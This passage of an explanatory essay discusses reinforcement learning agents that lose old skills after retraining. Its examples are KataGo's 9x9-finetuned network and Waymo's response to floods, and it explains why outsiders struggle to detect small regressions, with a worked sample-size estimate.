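Another KataGo network is the clearest public example of a released agent that lost old skills. In 2023, KataGo's developers trained it for a few months exclusively on 9-by-9 positions. It became one of the strongest KataGo networks on that board, but the developers warn that it will have forgotten how to evaluate other board sizes accurately. The release notes, *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*, describe its evaluations on the 19-by-19 board as degraded and biased, and add that it seems to have forgotten some important opening sequences.

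The developers reported these observations without before-and-after scores. They expected the loss and offered the network as a separate download, so players could keep using the ordinary one on large boards. Passengers would not have that choice if a car company replaced its city software with a version retrained for country roads.

There appears to be no well-documented public case in which a company updated a deployed reinforcement learning agent for new conditions and the agent then got worse at its old tasks. This is weak evidence that such cases are rare, because outsiders would have trouble detecting them. For example, they can't run a robotaxi's previous software on current roads to compare it with the update. Tseng and colleagues could play the original version of KataGo against the repaired one because its old networks remain available. Liu and colleagues likewise found their coding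 agent's performance losses by testing saved weights on retired tasks.

A company may also respond to an incident without retraining the agent. After the floods, Waymo first updated its maps and restricted where its cars operated in heavy rain. Such limits can make the service less useful in places it used to cover, but they don't mean the policy has lost a skill. An outsider who sees only fewer completed trips can't tell whether the company limited the service or the policy got worse.

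Small losses are hard to detect even with good records. Suppose an update doubles the failure rate on ordinary city trips from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. An analyst would need about 235,000 trips before the update and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Waymo completes 235,000 trips in about half a week, so it could find such a loss quickly if it recorded every failure, but a journalist or regulator with only a few incident reports could not.
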